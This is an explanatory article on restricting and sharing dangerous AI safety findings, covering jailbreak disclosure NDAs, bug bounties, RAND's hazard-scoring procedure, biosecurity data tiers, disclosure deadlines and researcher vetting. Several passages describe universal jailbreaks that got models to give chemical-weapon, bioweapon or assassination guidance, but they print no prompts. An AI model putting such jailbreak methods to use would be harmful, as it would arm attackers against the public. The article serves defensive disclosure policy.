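# Vetted access to dangerous AI safety findings: non-disclosure agreements, trusted-researcher lists and how they fail

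## What vetted access is and why it is used

Vetted access is a way of sharing research results that could help someone do serious harm. The holder shares them only with people whose identity and purpose they have checked and who accept conditions on their use. The usual condition is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to pass on specified information. AI companies, outside researchers and a few scientific bodies now handle some findings about AI systems this way, especially those related to biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They took much of the practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program have customarily kept it private for a few months while its maker fixes it.

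In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind the Grok models. A universal jailbreak is one prompt or method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work on safeguards with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies compares it to a recipe because it repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information, whereas a lesser jailbreak might produce a single toxic remark. xAI's reward programme for security flaws did not cover the behaviour of its models and directed researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent that address partly redacted screenshots in which the model gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave,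 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

Suppose that another researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets past a different model's biology safeguards. Whom can she tell?

If she posts the jailbreak on social media, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. If she wants to report it to the developer, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For biological and chemical weapons, that route is a private bug bounty, which rewards accepted participants for reporting flaws. The prize can be large, such as the $50,000 that OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers for a universal jailbreak, but she would have to apply, sign an NDA and let the company grade her submission. The NDA may stop her from telling a government about the jailbreak, or from warning a rival developer if it also works on their model. If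 she tells nobody, the flaw remains for others to find.

A dangerous finding is a true result about an AI system, or made with one, that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. Its holder is the person or body that has the finding and decides who may see it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the risk that comes with such a finding an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, publishing a correction, which can counter a false claim, does not help against a jailbreak that works.

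Bostrom also distinguished the forms such information can take, which matters to anyone who wants to withhold only part of a finding. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Even learning that something is possible can lead others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent option that was already public, because an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must choose among them. A researcher can remove a jailbreak prompt from a paper much more easily than they can conceal that the prompt exists and works on a particular model.

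### Four kinds of finding

What a holder should do depends a good deal on who can repair the underlying problem, and how fast.

The reason for secrecy is easiest to see when the finding is a weakness in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak. The developer can usually repair the weakness, but until then anyone with an account can use the prompt if it is public. Secrecy matters less after the repair, though it may still help because the same method may work on another company's model.

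A measured dangerous capability is a test result showing, for example, that a model can talk a beginner through some step of making a weapon. There is no simple patch because the ability is part of the model, so the developer can mostly just add safeguards or withhold the model. Much of the hazard is that attackers can learn from a published score which model is worth attacking and for what. But governments and the public need the same scores to decide how worried to be. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, reserves the label "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could use to cause broad and serious harm with little or no modification. By that definition, a headline score would probably not count, but the transcripts of the model's answers might.

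When an AI system finds a software vulnerability, the flaw is usually in another company's product, so the AI developer knows about it but the other company has to fix it. Apple credited Anthropic with three fixes and OpenAI with four in its notes for iOS 27.2, an October 2026 iPhone update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). A fix also does not protect everyone at once. On 28 September Apple fixed a separate flaw that attackers may already have exploited, but owners of some older iPhones waited about four weeks longer for the fix.

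A hazardous method or dataset, such as the AI-redesigned toxins in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, would help an attacker whichever model they used, so no AI company can remove the danger by changing its own model. The material stays dangerous until defences elsewhere improve, and in the meantime other scientists may have good reasons to want it.

### From full publication to secrecy

Someone with a dangerous finding has options besides publishing it or keeping silent. Biologists have tried most of them, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how several attempts went.

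Full publication lets everyone check a result and build defences on it, but it also gives the result to attackers. In 2001 Australian researchers who were working on a way to control mouse numbers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that someone might do the same with smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government leaned towards publication, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it had shown that vaccines alone might not be enough. Others still thought that it should never have appeared, and the dispute is hard to settle because nobody can know what would have happened without the paper.

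Redaction means publishing a result without the part that an attacker most needs. In 2013 two papers described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers asked to publish without depositing the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed, on the ground that no antitoxin yet existed. The decision sharply limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The stated reason for the redaction was wrong, and withholding the sequence had made the mistake harder to catch.

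Vetted sharing sends the missing details to people who have been checked. If a few competent laboratories had received the toxin sequence from the start, they could have tested the claim early without the sequence becoming public. This approach takes a good deal of work and judgement, because someone has to decide who qualifies, write the conditions, store the material safely and answer requests, possibly for years.

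Secrecy contains a hazard only until someone talks or someone else makes the same discovery, and it gives defenders nothing to work with. It also has to start early. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one, and a long public controversy followed. Lewis and colleagues warn that such late attempts at secrecy draw attention to the information they are meant to contain and show bad actors which approaches experts fear most. For extreme risks, Atanda and colleagues add a step beyond secrecy, which is to halt the research before it produces a result.

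### Three directions of travel

Vetted access works differently depending on who has the finding and who wants it.

When an outside researcher reports a finding to a developer, the researcher is often the one who signs the NDA, so the contract restrains the source of the information much more than the recipient. The researcher also has few ways to make the developer act. In July 2026 the British security firm Mindgard found that jailbreaks could get two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to give instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, according to Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*. Moonshot later opened an internal review. xAI is not known to have done the same for Barton-Cooper.

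Developers and governments also share findings with each other, and a government that receives one may have the power to shut a product down. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of a jailbreak that concerned cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic disabled the model for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If Anthropic's account is right, a company had to withdraw a product over a finding without a full written explanation of it. Findings about measured capabilities mostly have to pass from developers to governments, since a developer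 can test a model long before any government sees it.

In the remaining direction, a holder shares material with outside scientists who want to replicate or extend the work. This comes closest to ordinary scientific exchange. The holder sets the terms, and applicants have to show who they are and why they need the material. Scientists who want the restricted files from Microsoft's protein study, for example, have to do both.

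### The case for a middle course

Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might use it, and they reject a single scale from openness to secrecy. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably already know an easily found result or will soon find it, so sharing it widely adds little risk. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, most of them may never find even an easy result on their own, so publishing it can help them. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors.

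A universal jailbreak fits the second of those situations rather well. Finding one takes some skill and patience, and using one takes hardly any.

Defenders, meanwhile, need the details of a finding. A developer that knows only that someone has defeated its biology safeguards can do very little, but with the actual prompts it can do a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Replicators also need the details, as the botulinum case showed, because a frightening claim that nobody can check may be false. Vetted access is an attempt to give the details to people who need them while withholding them from people who should not have them. The argument for it depends on how well the holder can tell the two groups apart.

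### The case against it

Critics complain that vetted access, as companies run it, protects the companies first, though few of them want working prompts for weapons advice on social media. OpenAI (2025) put all prompts, completions, findings and communications in its biology bounty under NDA. Anthropic's programme, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, bars disclosure of even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. A permanent ban seems to serve no security purpose once the flaw is fixed. If the jailbreak might still work on other companies' models, that is a reason to tell those companies, which the NDAs do not clearly allow. The developer, which has a reputation to protect, also grades the severity of flaws in its own models. Outsiders cannot learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them.

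The secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If that is typical, others will eventually rediscover restricted results without being told of them. Keeping any single jailbreak secret would then protect little, and it would hide the general weakness from everyone who might press for a fix.

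Restricting access also harms science. Lewis and colleagues relay the argument that sharing knowledge freely may be the only way to learn which risks of misuse are real, and that censorship drives worrying research underground. Atanda and colleagues complain that review of risky biology in the United States is slow and opaque. The advisory board there has admitted that the rules caught only a small fraction of the relevant work.

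Barton-Cooper and Gleave are parties to the dispute: one of them wrote to xAI and got no reply, and the other runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. However, the NDA terms are public, so their charge that the silence is too broad is well founded. Their charge that companies play down severity rests more on the companies' incentives than on documented cases. The remedy they propose is itself a form of vetted access. Harmful outputs and full prompts would stay under NDA, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and there would be exceptions for governments and other affected developers. The disagreement is mostly about how long the silence should last, what it should cover and who can end it. On those points the critics have the stronger case, at least for flaws that a developer has already repaired.

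### Three ways to fail

Even on better terms, vetted access can admit the wrong people. Purpose is hard to check from outside, particularly in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask many of the same questions. Anthropic had this problem with access to its models, rather than to findings about them. In 2026 it blocked several users who had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work, but it could not tell whether their intentions were benign, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

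The information can also leak from people authorized to have it, when a recipient talks, a thief breaks into a server, or a frustrated researcher publishes it to force a repair. Bostrom observed that secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices the attempt to conceal it may infer that it is valuable and try harder to work it out.

Vetted access can also shut out competent people. Stricter checks stop more impostors but also more independent researchers, who work outside the AI developers and often have no university or company to vouch for them. Others choose not to take part. When OpenAI opened its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the work matched their interests closely, but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

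## Deciding what to restrict and when to lift the restriction

Before anyone vets a recipient or drafts an NDA, the holder of a finding has to decide that it is too dangerous to publish. In the bird flu case, the argument over that decision began after the papers had gone to journals, when it could no longer be settled quietly. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, has drawn up a procedure for its own projects that begins while researchers are still writing the proposal.

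### RAND's procedure

The lead researcher first fills in a short form, which Atanda and colleagues expect to take under half an hour. It covers whether the project is likely to turn up a new type of information hazard, create another instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. Researchers who answer no can skip the detailed hazard questions. Otherwise, they describe the worrying information, who might misuse it, how severe the harm is likely to be and ways to reduce it. They also list the benefits that would be lost if the work never happened or stayed hidden. Managers then decide whether the project can go ahead and on what terms.

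The team fills in a longer form within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, because by then it should know what kind of results to expect. For four of the form's 16 questions, the team estimates the likelihood of a risk from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), a scale condensed from the seven-step one that US intelligence analysts use. It scores impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on questions about managing the consequences of misuse. The team then averages the scores on each scale, converts each average into what RAND calls an anchored score and looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid.

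The grid sorts findings into four risk groups, each with a default action. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. If the risk is intermediate, the team publishes its results but leaves out hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive datasets. If the risk is high, the team does the research but shares the results only with selected people who need to know them. If the risk is critical, the team does not do the research. Vetted access is the default for only one of the four groups. One of RAND's expert advisers doubted that even need-to-know sharing can contain information once a government has it.

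In hard cases, managers can convene a review board of internal and outside experts to recommend an outcome, but the managers make the final decision. At the end of the project, before publication, the team fills in both forms again to catch hazards that nobody predicted.

### An invented finding

Suppose two researchers at a policy institute want to measure how reliably a chatbot refuses dangerous biology questions. They answer "maybe" on the first form because their tests could reveal a way around the refusals. The managers approve the project on the condition that the transcripts stay on an encrypted drive.

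In week six the researchers find a style of questioning that gets past the refusals in about half of their attempts. The answers would help someone with laboratory training a little and a beginner hardly at all. On the longer form, they score the four likelihood questions 3, 4, 2 and 3, for an average of 3, and the four impact questions 2, 3, 1 and 2, for an average of 2. Atanda and colleagues place a finding with these averages in the intermediate group. The researchers may therefore publish the refusal rate and a general account of the weakness, but not the wording of the questions or the transcripts.

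That seems a sensible result, but averaging can hide one catastrophic answer among three mild ones. Impact scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 also average 2. The managers read the team's written answers as well as its scores, but they would have to notice the 5 themselves.

The grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same likelihood band. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 10 at the lower probability and 1,000 at the higher. They advise managers to calculate the expected harm of such disasters directly and compare it with the expected harm of other rare disasters. Jailbreaks for weapons advice often need this treatment, because hardly any of the people who might use one are both willing and able to build a weapon.

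The scores are guesses, with little history to base them on. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which drew on published journal articles but never achieved the mass release its planners wanted. Lewis and colleagues suggest two questions that are easier to answer than how likely misuse is: how much the information adds to what is already widely available, and how many other pieces an attacker would still need. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. If the invented chatbot only repeats textbooks, the researchers have probably scored it too high, but if it supplies the one step that people normally learn from an experienced colleague, they have scored it too low.

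A larger gap is that the four default actions don't include telling the chatbot's developer, who could fix the weakness. RAND calls its list a starting guide, so managers could add that step. The step is missing because RAND built the procedure for work on pathogens, which nobody can patch.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Scientists could sort whole categories of material in advance instead of scoring each finding separately. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new virus data that could be used to train AI models. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels.

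| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Records of who used what, limits on download rates, alerts for unusual behaviour |
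| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance to treatment in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of the data's origin, misuse detection across institutions |

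From level 3 up, the data stays on a locked-down system. Scientists send their code to it, and only outputs that have passed a check can leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY.

The evidence for the levels is that withholding data seems to weaken models. When the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, the models did worse on virus-related tasks. But several existing models predict how well viruses thrive from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels protect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they will have to revise the scheme if models can learn enough from sequences.

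### Whether the levels fit a jailbreak or a capability score

The data levels sort data by topic, and the topic of a dataset on what makes a virus spread stays the same for decades. A jailbreak's danger depends on which models it works on, which can change overnight when a developer updates one. A scheme for jailbreaks would have to sort them by other facts, such as whether the developer has fixed the flaw, whether the method works on other companies' models and how much skill it takes to use.

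Most of the safeguards are also designed for large files. A limit on download rates stops a thief from copying a database, but not a jailbreak short enough to fit on one screen. Hidden marks in a dataset can help trace a leak, but a recipient can remove marks from a prompt by rewording it. A secure environment would suit the transcripts of a dangerous-capability test, which replicators may need to analyse in bulk. It would not suit the test score, because such environments are designed to let out summary statistics like scores.

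*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of the biosecurity group NTI|bio, offers a more useful model. It grades biological AI tools into four risk levels and sets the checks on users according to both the risk level and the type of access. Someone holding a jailbreak could restrict it in the same way. Anyone might learn that it exists, researchers with a known identity might get a description of the method, and only the affected developers and a few people replicating the finding would get the working prompt.

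The procedural parts of the data-level proposal carry over best to AI safety, where a researcher waiting for permission to describe a jailbreak needs them as much as a virologist does. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules clear enough that two committees would classify the same data alike, a guaranteed time limit for each decision and a right of appeal to a neutral body.

### When several people hold the same finding

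One group's careful decision to withhold a finding does not keep it secret if other groups have it too. Suppose that five research groups each know of the same dangerous jailbreak, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

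If n holders each have an independent chance p of wrongly publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten holders at 10% it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. To keep the combined risk for five holders to 10%, each would have to err only about 2% of the time. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse, which arises whenever any one member of a group can act alone and the others cannot undo the act. In effect, whoever judges the danger least accurately, or cares about it least, decides whether the finding is published.

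The usual remedy is for the holders to decide together. If the five groups publish only when at least three vote in favour, the chance of a wrong publication falls from 41% to just under 1%. If they require unanimity, it falls to one in 100,000.

Requiring unanimity, however, gives each group a veto. Suppose that publication would be right, perhaps because defenders badly need the details, and that each of the five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%, so a single mistaken group can now cause wrongful secrecy instead of wrongful publication. A majority vote makes both errors unlikely in this example, but holders of dangerous material tend to end up giving everyone a veto because nobody wants to overrule a worried colleague.

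James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, described the review of a report that his company wrote with Microsoft. According to a National Academies account of his remarks, the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that reviewers could argue about categories of hazard instead of their fears.

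The formula also assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently. If all five groups have read the same misleading guidance, they may all be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10% however many groups there were, and voting would not lower it. Real groups fall somewhere in between, so the curse is weaker, and voting helps less, than the formula implies. Holders can also vote only with others they know about. A group that finds the same jailbreak next month will not have agreed to abide by the vote, and contacting other possible holders in advance tells them that there is something to find.

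### How a restriction ends

Computer security has the clearest rules for ending secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker of a flawed product a 90-day embargo, an agreed period of secrecy in which to prepare a fix. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team gives users 30 days to install the update before it publishes the details. If not, the team can publish when the 90 days run out.

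Willis (2025) describes a delay before users can install a security fix. A chip maker may repair its driver quickly, but the phone companies that use the chip take much longer to pass the repair on. His team therefore changed its policy in July 2025 and now publishes a notice about a week after each report, naming the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis argues that this does not help attackers, because until the deadline the team withholds technical details and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. He also hopes the industry now accepts that the existence of software flaws is neither surprising nor alarming.

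Google Project Zero's public list suggests that deadlines work fairly well but do not guarantee a repair. As of 3 November 2026, fixes for flaws reported that year had taken from less than a day to 101 days, and six reports had passed their deadline with no fix. For most of the repaired flaws, the team did not know when the first user's device had received the update.

AI has strained this system by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's model as strikingly capable at computer security tasks. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models to the maintainers of open-source software. It knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Thousands more candidates were waiting for a human to check them,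 and some confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had time to report them. A finding can thus stay secret for months because it is in a queue, without anyone deciding that it should.

Anthropic is nevertheless about to shorten its deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, the company will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws, but they are harder to defend if volunteer maintainers cannot keep up. The one-in-eight figure suggests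 that many cannot, though it includes recently reported flaws that maintainers have had little time to fix.

A restriction can also become pointless if the information comes out another way. Anthropic's policy lets the company shorten the 30-day wait if the details are already public, which seems right, since silence then mainly hurts defenders. The holder should still check exactly what is public, because if only a rumour is circulating, attackers may learn from official confirmation that the method works.

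Sometimes the holder changes its mind. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, at first under confidentiality agreements that the partners had requested. The company later relaxed the terms so that partners could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been privately pressing for findings to be shared outside the group. People outside the agreements seem to have had a clearer interest in ending them than the partners did.

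A review can move a finding to a lower tier. Bloomfield and colleagues would remove restrictions from data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers need it immediately. A custodian, which stores restricted findings for others, may have its own rule for declassifying them. Reviews should also be able to tighten access. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more hazardous over time, for example when a technique an attacker would need is about to become much cheaper.

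### Flaws with no complete fix

A 90-day deadline assumes that someone can fix the flaw in that time. Programmers can usually correct faulty code so that the same attack stops working, but an AI developer can block a jailbreak prompt and still be open to a variant of it a week later. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar problem with a safeguard built into a model. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but some of the researchers behind the Bloomfield proposal later trained the model further on such genomes. This made it better at predicting which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall it to repair the safeguard.

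Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software flaw. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, an administrator can often turn off the affected feature or disconnect the machine. The public can do little about a chatbot that will explain how to make a weapon. Publishing the working prompt would put pressure on the developer, but it would also give the prompt to anyone who wants to misuse it. Applying the 90-day rule strictly to universal jailbreaks in biology would therefore be a mistake.

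Keeping everything secret until a complete fix exists would also be a mistake, since there may never be one. It would be better to set different dates for different parts of the finding. A notice that somebody has reported a serious jailbreak in a named model could appear within a week, as Project Zero's notices do. Willis's point that the existence of flaws is no surprise applies at least as well to chatbots, since researchers have found many universal jailbreaks by combining public techniques. A general description could follow after a fixed period, whether or not the repair is perfect, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The prompts and the harmful answers could stay restricted, with a date set for reviewing them.

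A capability score doesn't need this kind of deadline because there is no fix to wait for. The developer can publish the score when it releases the model and restrict the transcripts.

### Proving possession without publishing

A researcher who keeps a finding secret for months may later have to prove that she had it all along, or that she has not improved her account of it since. She can do so with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown file from its string, or make a second file with the same string.

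The researcher writes up her finding, calculates the hash of the write-up and posts only the hash, somewhere that records the date. When she publishes the write-up months later, anyone can run the same program on it. If the strings match, she had that exact text on the day she posted the hash. If Barton-Cooper had done this when he emailed xAI, he could have proved later what he knew at the time without showing anyone the screenshots. He would still have needed the email to prove that he had told the company.

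Outsiders can sometimes work out a short secret from its hash by guessing. If a developer hashes only the sentence "The model scored 37%", anyone who guesses the wording can hash all 101 whole-number scores and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the text before hashing and reveal that string along with the text.

Anthropic has used the technique for the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and its other models found. Its public ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each with a hash made by the standard SHA-3-512 method. Before the company notifies a maintainer, outsiders see only the hash and a date. Once it has sent the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It adds the name of the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a mark. This matters because a holder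 who could delete entries might post hashes of many contradictory claims and later reveal only those that proved correct.

The ledger's commitment dates do not prove when a hash was made, because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm proof has to rely on the date the hash first appeared in public, for instance in an archived copy of the page. A hash also cannot show that a flaw is real. For that, Anthropic relies on outside security firms, which had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

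### Who checks the holder

Institutions can call a finding dangerous to hide something merely embarrassing, and they can restrict a finding for years because nobody makes them review it. RAND's procedure leaves room for both problems. The managers who decide whether to withhold a result also run the institution that produced it, and they choose when to consult the review board. The last scheduled assessment comes before publication, so there is no set date for reconsidering a result that stays secret. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short. They suggest that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymised cases or totals, which would at least let outsiders see how often managers choose secrecy.

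Bloomfield and colleagues think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for this kind of data, and they want the US Congress to create an independent board to write the rules. They cite the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology and also decides who may see certain genetic data. Its committees can take months to answer requests, scientists have complained that some refusals seem aimed at disfavoured lines of research, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

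Academics who hold a dangerous finding are also under pressure to publish, which may influence them more than the fear of embarrassment. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a university researcher who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward open publications, code and models, and that most would not count a restricted release as a real contribution. A professor with a dangerous finding is therefore more likely to publish too much, while a company with a jailbreak in its own product is more likely to publish too little, so the same rule will not correct both.

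Project Zero offers the best evidence that a holder can bind itself to a rule. Of the six overdue reports on its list in November 2026, five concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android system, and three of those were more than four months past the deadline. Google had strong reasons to leave them out, but the team had announced the rule in advance, with no exception for its employer.

Anthropic's ledger shows that a published schedule makes delays visible but does not prevent them. Nearly three weeks after the ledger opened, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed by the 90-day deadline, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. The delays may have been justified, since disclosure policies usually allow extensions, but VulnCheck could ask about them only because the deadline was public. Under the bounty NDAs that OpenAI and Anthropic use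 for jailbreaks, outsiders have no list to check and no date when the secrecy ends.

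## How researchers are vetted

A holder that shares a finding with only some people usually runs several checks on each person, because no single check settles whether to trust a stranger. Companies that make synthetic DNA already screen customers this way to control who can buy the genes of a deadly virus. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) adapts their methods to biological AI tools, which it sorts into four risk levels. Anyone who wanted full access to a tool at the highest level would have to prove who they are, what they have done before and what project they need it for.

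### What each check proves

An identity check confirms that an applicant is a real person with a particular name, typically by matching a passport photograph to a selfie. It lets the organization holding the finding turn away people it has already banned, and gives it someone to pursue if the finding leaks. Much of the benefit is probably deterrence, since some people with bad plans will not want to give their name. But the check doesn't show what an applicant intends to do. Someone with genuine documents, no criminal record and a plan to misuse the finding will pass, and so may someone with stolen documents who fools the camera.

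Proof of affiliation shows that an institution has taken the applicant on, and that a manager or an ethics committee could probably object to what they do. The simplest proof is a working university email address, but universities also give those to students and visitors, and some let people keep them after they leave. An impostor can also register a company and build a website for it. Impostors are easier to catch by phoning the institution, but a real employee can still misuse a finding without the employer knowing.

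A track record is harder to invent. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at an applicant's publications, conference appearances and entry in ORCID, a public register of researchers. Years of published work show that the applicant knows the field and has a reputation to lose. They also show that the applicant has the skills to misuse the finding, so in biology this check favours the people who could do the most harm with it. It doesn't help in judging gifted newcomers, who have little or no record to check.

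For the most dangerous tools, Carter and Butchello also propose that the holder verify the applicant's stated purpose, for instance by reading the grant paperwork or speaking to a colleague who knows the plans. DNA companies often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer for their riskiest orders. These steps establish that a project exists, but the applicant may have other plans too. The stated purpose is more useful for deciding how much to send. A researcher testing a filter against jailbreaks, for example, may need a few dozen harmful prompts but no explanation of how to produce more.

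Checks on an applicant's computer systems guard against theft of the finding by others. The holder may require encrypted storage, physical security keys or a computer with no internet connection. It often has to take the applicant's word that these measures are in place, and they don't stop the applicant from misusing the finding, because the applicant has access to it.

Monitoring after admission is the only check on what people do rather than what they can show about themselves. Several experts told Carter and Butchello that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries could flag unusual use. However, a patient attacker can behave normally for months. And although a company can log what a customer types into its model, someone who shares a jailbreak cannot see what the recipient does after reading it.

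Even with all these checks, someone still has to weigh incomplete evidence. Carter and Butchello accept that the outcome depends on the good-faith judgement of whoever decides.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI documents one such series of checks in some detail. Trusted Access, part of its Daybreak line of cybersecurity products, gives approved customers models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI vets these customers to use a model, not to read a finding, but someone who wanted to see a restricted jailbreak would face the same questions about who they are, whom they work for, what they want it for and how they will keep it safe.

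OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how vetting affects what a model will do for a user. When OpenAI asked for code to exploit a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, and the version for vetted defenders wrote it. When OpenAI asked for a test of the code against a live website, the defenders' version refused, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered to a smaller group of specialists, built a tool to do it. A criminal could type exactly the same request as a security tester hired by the website's owner. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check helps only with the first of these.

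At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered two tiers:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Authorised security assessments that go beyond this, and controlled research on vulnerabilities |
| Who can apply | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses only |
| Models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | The Blue models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
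| Further approval | None for these models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Account security | Individuals need a physical security key | The business must make staff sign in through its own central system |

For either tier, OpenAI considers proof of identity and other signs of trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It may also ask about an organisation's security capabilities. Red requires separate approval, but OpenAI does not publish what more a Red applicant must prove. Because OpenAI considers usefulness as well as safety, it could reject a harmless applicant whose project seems too small to matter.

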